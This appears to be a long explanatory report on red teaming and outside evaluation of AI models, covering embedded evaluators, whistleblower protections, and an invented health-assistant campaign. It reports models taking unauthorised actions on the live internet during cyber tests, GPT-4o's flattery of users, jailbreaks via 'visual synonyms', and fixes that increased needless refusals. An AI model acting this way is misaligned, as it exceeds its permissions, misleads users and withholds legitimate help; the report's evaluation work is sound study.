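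The evidence for alarm fatigue comes mainly from hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 serious events linked to medical alarms between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. It cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms required no action from staff, who had learnt to silence or ignore them. Safety teams at AI companies are probably tempted to ignore alarms too. The health campaign's model grader flagged 1,000 conversations, and more than half contained no violation. If every flag had led to a phone call, the release owner would soon have stopped answering. The triage rules therefore apply only to findings that a pharmacist has read.

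Release dates put pressure on everyone involved. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Both accounts may be right, since automation can make many tests faster. But it doesn't speed up an argument about whether a borderline finding should delay a launch, and a shorter review leaves less time for one. These reports don't establish whether OpenAI released a model despite a finding that a longer review would have resolved.

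### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related information after other processes have failed. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

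In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI didn't specify what information was involved.

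The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

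Both sides connect the dismissals with information that reached outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* treats the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. A researcher could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something the rules forbade. The company could also have enforced those rules more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders can't tell which happened.

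Earlier cases are similarly hard to judge because OpenAI gave reasons that were unrelated to safety concerns and that outsiders couldn't check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said he was told that a memo he wrote about security was why he was fired rather than just warned. The main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO reports that the company's stated reason was discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

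*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues. No survey has measured this effect. The prediction is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know which message broke the rules can only protect themselves by sending fewer. OpenAI could reduce the effect without discussing the three researchers by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions.

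### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The law covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the same kind of job and the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

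An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This arrangement suits cases like those at OpenAI, in which the employer gives a different reason for the punishment.

SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of protected reports. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only over his messages to METR, the act probably wouldn't protect those messages. He would have a better case if he had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected legal violations more generally.

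Contractors have weaker protection under SB 53, although they do much of the probing and rating. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers many independent contractors and protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports.

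Few of these protections would help a pharmacist on the health campaign who thinks the release owner has wrongly dismissed a finding about an unsafe dose, because the danger isn't catastrophic in California's sense and the pharmacist is a contractor. The planners therefore write into every contract that anyone on the campaign can take a disputed P0 or P1 to the company's medical director, who doesn't report to the release owner and has to answer in writing within two working days. The contract also states that the confidentiality clause doesn't prevent anyone from telling a regulator about a danger to patients.

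## Outside evaluators: access, independence and the right to publish

The pharmacists on the health campaign can appeal to the medical director, but the developer still pays them and owns what they write. An evaluator from another organisation can usually be more critical, because nobody at the developer decides on their next job. But they have less access than an employee, who can ask a colleague why a filter was off. They see only what the developer has agreed to show them, and may publish only what the contract allows.

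Until recently, many outside evaluators tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk then depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside an AI company. The argument is still sound, because evaluators cannot judge how a company monitors its internal models by chatting with the product.

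For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chain of thought.

### "Employee-like" access and what OpenAI offered

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Sam Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

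Anthropic's arrangement with METR began on October 15. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

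A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR have tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the agreements.

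| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Access | Terms that affect what readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable |
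| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many old transcripts | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
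| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems during training, seen from inside the model | Researchers embedded at the company | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some lessons |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right on the published terms, because an employee can follow a worrying lead from one training run into the next without a new agreement.

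The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction for the public. Those models are the main reason for putting evaluators inside the company, and Transluce will have access to at least one of them. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's management will read them. But if the committee does nothing, outsiders may never learn that action was needed.

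Under another unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark by someone who misunderstood the question. It also lets OpenAI choose which remarks to confirm, although Apollo can report a refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

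Both Apollo and Transluce insisted on the right to describe such limits publicly, which Apollo calls a "meta-transparency" right. Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI declined. These rights matter because a reader who knows that the developer refused access to some records won't mistake the lack of findings about them for good news.

### Money, friends and authority

Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reasons to check who enters its offices, but it could use the same power to keep out a persistent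 critic.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its work looks much like a contractor's. The work may be just as useful, since an engineer doesn't need to be independent to be good at finding faults in a training run, but Goodfire's published lessons deserve less weight as an outside verdict on OpenAI.

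In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

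The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR's main power over Anthropic is that it could tell the public if the company shut it out or ignored its advice. The social ties matter too, though METR's willingness to publish disagreements, described below, is some evidence that they don't decide its conclusions. Money is probably less of a problem, because METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and should be able to expand without selling its services to the companies it assesses.

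Another weakness of a small field is that many checks can depend on the same evaluator. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, has staff at Anthropic, and works inside OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also chose METR to review one of AISI's own incidents. If METR habitually overlooks some kind of danger, all of these checks may miss it.

Good access also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims that a developer makes. The OpenAI pilot tests four claims, including one that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. If a claim turns out to be false, the developer has to drop it or fix the problem, whereas it can much more easily accept a general opinion that it is "responsible" without changing anything.

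### What METR saw in October

METR's October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), shows how much an outside review depends on its terms. It examined one section of a report that Anthropic had completed in August. In that section, Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also includes Claude's own review of the argument, which makes an outside reading more valuable.

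The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access, so they didn't have that access. They could check whether the eight claims supported the conclusion and whether the argument left anything out. But if the report misdescribed a test, they had no raw results to compare it with.

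Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. In response to Anthropic's comments, they made minor changes to wording, clarified some points and improved some of the methodology. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the published conclusions are METR's own. The episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a harsh review, and a right to veto or redact may make authors cautious even when the company doesn't use it.

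A veto also distorts the overall published record. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and developers block two of those three. The public sees one unfavourable review out of eight, about 13% instead of 30%, even though every published sentence is honest. METR faced a similar problem in an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, where the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

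The terms had improved by November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

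On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR could see that the public couldn't. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording could be true and still be more reassuring than the private wording, and only someone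 with access to both versions could point this out.

The November work was better informed than the October review but harder for anyone else to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself says often had several plausible interpretations. That is a drawback, but the alternative was to trust Anthropic's judgement of the same evidence.

In this part of the example, which is also invented, the developer of the health assistant invites the pharmacy department of a hospital that has no financial tie to the developer. The contract lets the hospital's pharmacists read all 400 transcripts and publish a report. The developer has 14 days to request cuts, but only of personal data and the wording of attacks, and the report must mark each cut.

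The pharmacists randomly sample 100 of the 280 conversations that both raters had passed, and find two unsafe doses. That suggests about six missed violations among the 280, though the true number could be from two to about 20. Both new cases fit findings the lead has already recorded. The lead keeps the campaign's total of 84 and prints the hospital's estimate beside it. A reviewer who had only the lead's report, as METR had only Anthropic's, could not have found either case.

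### Fixes that came from government testers

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest public example of outside findings leading to repairs. It describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and with AISI under voluntary agreements.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out computer tasks for the user, and found two security flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then found a way to combine the flaws with a weakness in the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. A team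 with only security specialists, or only AI specialists, might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless.

AISI's work took longer, starting in May 2025 with tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans for the testers. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds of testing.

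AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policy, and trained its classifiers further. AISI judged that the whole system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding an attack that worked across many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

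This is OpenAI's own account of a success, and it gives no success rates from before and after the fixes. It is still good evidence that the arrangement can work, because it links specific findings to specific repairs. The testers had time to try again after each repair and dealt directly with the engineers. Neither institute could have forced OpenAI to fix anything, so the result also depended on OpenAI wanting to fix the flaws.

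### When the tests reached real systems

Outside testing can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed several tests, separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which models reached real computer systems outside the exercise. In each case, the test environment or its permissions allowed this access.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no resulting harm, but in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

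OpenAI (2026) reported a separate case at Irregular, a company that tests the cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three Anthropic disclosed in July. A single evaluation partner built the tests in which all four happened.

| Tests | Why the internet was reachable | Who noticed | Who told whom |
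|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI had allowed access on purpose | AISI's security team, on July 28 | AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, told OpenAI on August 3 and published on August 4 |
| Irregular | Irregular's environment was misconfigured | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29; affected outsiders also received notice |
| Anthropic's partner | The environment was misconfigured | Anthropic, while searching old transcripts | Anthropic published three cases on July 30 and the fourth on September 9, and notified those affected |

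AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. OpenAI did not learn of its model's part until six days after the discovery. If other testers were using the same model in a similar set-up, OpenAI could not have warned them during that time.

Whoever runs the test environment has the first responsibility for containment, because only they can see the traffic and cut the connection. AISI largely accepts this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider this soon enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring caught the activity, but AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. The instructions didn't explain which uses of the internet were allowed, and in some runs a mistake in the task made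 it look impossible to solve within the rules.

Developers share the responsibility when they agree to lower a model's safeguards, as both developers had done here so that testers could measure its full abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents as a failure of operational security, and also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A better-behaved model would have stopped, but containment can't depend on good behaviour when the evaluator's job is to find out whether the model behaves well.

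AISI has since started requiring staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also checks that models can solve a task in the intended way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI promised to review how it approves requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, when a test has to stop, and how quickly partners must report an incident. Irregular is preparing a paper on safe testing.

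All of these are voluntary. The incident laws described earlier impose duties on developers, so they may not specifically require an independent evaluator to report that it let a model escape. The simplest remedy is to put a reporting deadline in the testing contract. A 24-hour deadline would have been easy to meet in the AISI case.

Outside scrutiny helped uncover one of these incidents before the outside review had properly begun. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The company found no further case as serious.

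Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. As developers share more secrets with outside evaluators, attackers have more to gain from breaking into these small organisations.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

All the evaluators described so far had an agreement with the developer. Many people who find faults, such as a university researcher, a journalist, or a pharmacist who notices a bad answer while using an app, have no such agreement. They can publish without asking anyone, but they see only the finished product and may break its terms of use by testing it.

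A bug bounty gives some outside evaluators access, usually with a promise not to sue people who follow its rules. But the company decides which flaws count. Anthropic's bounties on its biological weapons filters, for example, would not have covered evidence that a chatbot gives poor advice to people in mental distress. Bounties may also require secrecy, which can leave other companies with the same flaw unaware of it.

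The law only partly protects outside evaluators. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It was also written for security flaws, and it is much less certain whether it covers a researcher who provokes a model into giving racist answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, therefore asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more day to day, because a careful tester's prompts can look exactly like misuse.

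Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned this into a fuller proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and file a standard report with details such as the system version, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it breaks. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not only security flaws, and protect those who send them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because one flaw often appears in several companies' models and in products built on them.

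The last part addresses a problem that neither bounties nor embedded evaluators solve. Suppose a pharmacist at home finds that the health assistant ignores kidney disease. The fault might come from the assistant's instructions, in which case only its developer needs to know. If it comes from the underlying model, every other health app that uses that model may have it too, and the pharmacist cannot find out which apps those are.

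The main objection is that developers could receive more reports than they can check. Anyone can now use AI to produce hundreds of plausible reports, and Anthropic already finds more software flaws with its own models than its staff can check. A standard form helps because a developer can automatically rerun the steps and set aside reports that don't reproduce, provided it repeats the steps often enough to catch intermittent faults. A promise not to sue also needs limits. It should cover someone who tests their own account and reports what they find, but not someone who reads other patients' conversations to prove a point.

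### Auditors by December 31

The US government has also relied on promises so far. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the Accord asks for less than Altman had promised.

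The White House added deadlines on December 3, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

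## What developers do with the findings

The release owner has put the health assistant's release on hold and now has nine findings to resolve. A developer can respond to a finding in six main ways, and often combines several. The table shows when each one fits and how the health company uses it. The company and its figures are invented.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback | In the health campaign |
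|---|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | The rule is missing, vague or wrong | Nothing improves until engineers make the assistant follow the new rule | The assistant must ask for a missing fact, such as a child's weight, before giving a dose that depends on it |
| Retrain the model | The model makes the same mistake in many different wordings | It takes time and can make other behaviour worse | Engineers train the assistant on answers that the pharmacists have corrected |
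| Add a safeguard around the model | A program can recognise the harmful output, or the fix is urgent | It can block legitimate requests and miss unfamiliar wording | A separate check looks for illnesses anywhere in the conversation before the assistant gives a dose |
| Restrict access | The danger depends on who uses the model, or for what | Legitimate users lose out | No answers about children's doses at launch, because nobody on the team specialised in them |
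| Delay or withdraw | The harm is serious and no fix is ready | Users go without the product | No release while a P0 finding is open |
| Release and accept the risk | The remaining harm is small, or the developer can detect and reverse it | Users bear a risk they may not know about | P2 findings, with the release owner's reasons in writing |

### Matching the response to the fault

The quickest fix is often a safeguard outside the model. When OpenAI tested its DALL-E image generator, red teamers got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. Ahmad and colleagues report that the company strengthened those defences before release.

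Stricter safeguards also stop more legitimate work. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they cause friction for harmless users, and it lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The tenfold figure doesn't measure how much of the additional blocking was justified, because "potentially harmful" activity includes the work of people who defend networks.

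Restricting access can help when the same ability serves both attackers and defenders. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first, and to more defenders later. Governments can also ask for restrictions. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers who wanted GPT-5.6 in June 2026 needed clearance from the US government. Vetting users would do little to make the health assistant safer, because the people it could hurt are the patients it was built for.

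Delaying a release is useful if the developer uses the time to act on the findings. When tests in August 2026 couldn't rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks later.

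Delay matters most when the developer can't take the release back. In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the company's head of research, Aidan Clark: "This one can't be deprecated." Once people have downloaded such a model, the company can't switch it off for everyone as it could a faulty chatbot.

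OpenAI accepted a known risk when it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that staff would find it harder to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company pointed out that the evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Readers can dispute the decision because OpenAI published both the risk and its reasons. A company that leaves a finding in a queue until launch day also accepts the risk, but without anyone having decided to.

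### How ratings become training data

Developers need examples of better and worse behaviour to retrain a model, and a campaign produces plenty of both. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, an early example of this practice, Ganguli and colleagues trained a preference model on the crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses. The preference model scores any response for harmlessness.

A model of this kind learns from comparisons alone. If responses A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person will find A less harmful is

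1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the workers' choices as well as possible. The preference model can then score responses that no person has read.

Ganguli and colleagues used these scores in two ways. The first was rejection sampling, in which the language model wrote 16 responses and the workers saw only the two with the best scores. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires 16 responses each time. The second was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the language model needs to write only one response.

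The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, partly because they tended to be evasive. A preference model trained only on ratings of harm gives evasive answers good scores, so developers also need ratings of helpfulness.

The model can also learn the raters' mistakes. If crowdworkers who don't know the safe dose prefer the answer that sounds more careful, the model will learn to sound careful. The health company therefore has its pharmacists write a correct answer for each of the 84 violations and trains the assistant to prefer it to the original. But once engineers have trained the assistant on those conversations, good results on them no longer show how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

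### From a finding to a stored test

A regression test needs an input, a description of the right behaviour and a way to check for it. GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, and the right behaviour was easy to define because the assistant should use only its preset voices. Ahmad and colleagues report that the red teamers' recordings helped OpenAI build both safeguards and tests that detect departures from the preset voice. The GPT-4o system card (2024) describes one safeguard, a separate program that monitors the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. The model could still imitate the user, but the program limited the effect. According to the card, the safeguard might also interrupt legitimate conversations in languages other than English.

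The same recordings contained many voices and accents, so OpenAI also used them to check whether the model performed and refused equally well for different speakers.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI built a large automated test from a small number of human prompts. Open-ended red teaming had revealed gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas and gave the red teamers' prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more like them. In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for the image generator. Another copy of GPT-4 checked whether that language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

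This test is easy to repeat, but it checks the instructions rather than the finished picture, so it would miss an acceptable instruction that still produced a harmful image. The machine-written prompts are also likely to miss the same problems as the human-written ones, and a thousand variations on ten ideas are a less demanding test than a thousand separate ideas would be.

Stored tests also become too easy. OpenAI found that its older standard tests could no longer measure much progress because its models already did so well on them. It built harder tests from real conversations in which its existing models had given poor answers. It runs these without the surrounding safeguards to see what the model does by itself, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

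Stored tests will still miss new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff who used it saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from these failures.

Old failures can come back in later releases. OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found the model robust, but the next Astra release, GPT-6.2, was less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI responded by making the model refuse more high-risk requests, which only partly solved the problem.

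### Retesting the health assistant

The health company's engineers retrain the assistant and add the check for illnesses. The lead then replays each of the 84 successful attacks once, keeping the conversation unchanged up to the unsafe answer. Because the model grader misses about one violation in seven, the pharmacists read all 84 new answers themselves and find none unsafe.

After zero failures in 84 replays of these old attacks, the true failure rate could still be above zero, with an upper 95% limit of about 3.5%. If each replay had a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 84 safe answers would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/84), or about 3.5%.

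Reporting that failures fell from 84 to 0 would also be misleading. The lead chose these conversations because they had failed, and a failure that depends on chance may not recur even if nobody fixes anything. The conversation in finding no. 3 failed in only 15% of reruns. If all 84 were like it, the old assistant would have failed about 13 of them on a single replay. Luck is still a very unlikely explanation for zero failures, but the lead should replay the attacks on the old version too for a fair comparison.

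The red teamers then hold 200 new conversations, ten for each combination of user and medicine. Six contain an unsafe dose, a rate of 3% (95% interval about 1.4% to 6.4%), compared with 21% in the first campaign. The fix has clearly helped with unfamiliar attacks too, provided the red teamers tried as hard as before.

The company needs both the old and the new attacks. If it used only the old ones, it might conclude that the problem is solved when the assistant may only have learnt to handle those particular patients. In four of the six new violations, the user asks on behalf of a relative, and the new check covers only the user's own illnesses. The old attacks are still needed because a fault that appeared in only two of the first 400 conversations would have about a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 new ones.

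The lead also repeats the 50 ordinary dose questions. The old assistant needlessly refused four of them, and the new one refuses 13. Ten questions that used to get a useful answer no longer do, and only one has improved. If the fix had made no real difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Some of the safety improvement has therefore come from refusing people who needed an ordinary answer, and without these 50 questions the retest would have shown only the improvement. OpenAI also measures both unsafe answers and needless refusals, and reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

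One of the six new violations is a P0, so the release stays on hold. The engineers extend the check to relatives and stop it from blocking questions from healthy adults. The lead adds the six conversations to the stored tests, which now number 90, and orders another 200 attacks because the engineers have seen the last ones. This time the assistant passes all 90 stored tests and fails two of the new attacks, both P2. It also needlessly refuses five of the ordinary questions. The release owner approves the launch without answers about children's doses.

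Under a rule that one P0 stops the release, a company that tests less is less likely to find a P0 and have to stop. The planners therefore decide before each round how many new attacks it will include.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the mistake with unusual frankness in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

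The update combined several changes that had looked useful individually. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, most of OpenAI's stored tests showed good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version reacted favourably. However, some of the experienced testers who talk with each new OpenAI model before release felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. None explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it.

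The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The account uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell from it who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

The problem was obvious by Sunday, April 27. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good.

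The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then used that approval as one of its checks. People tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery could improve the trial's result.

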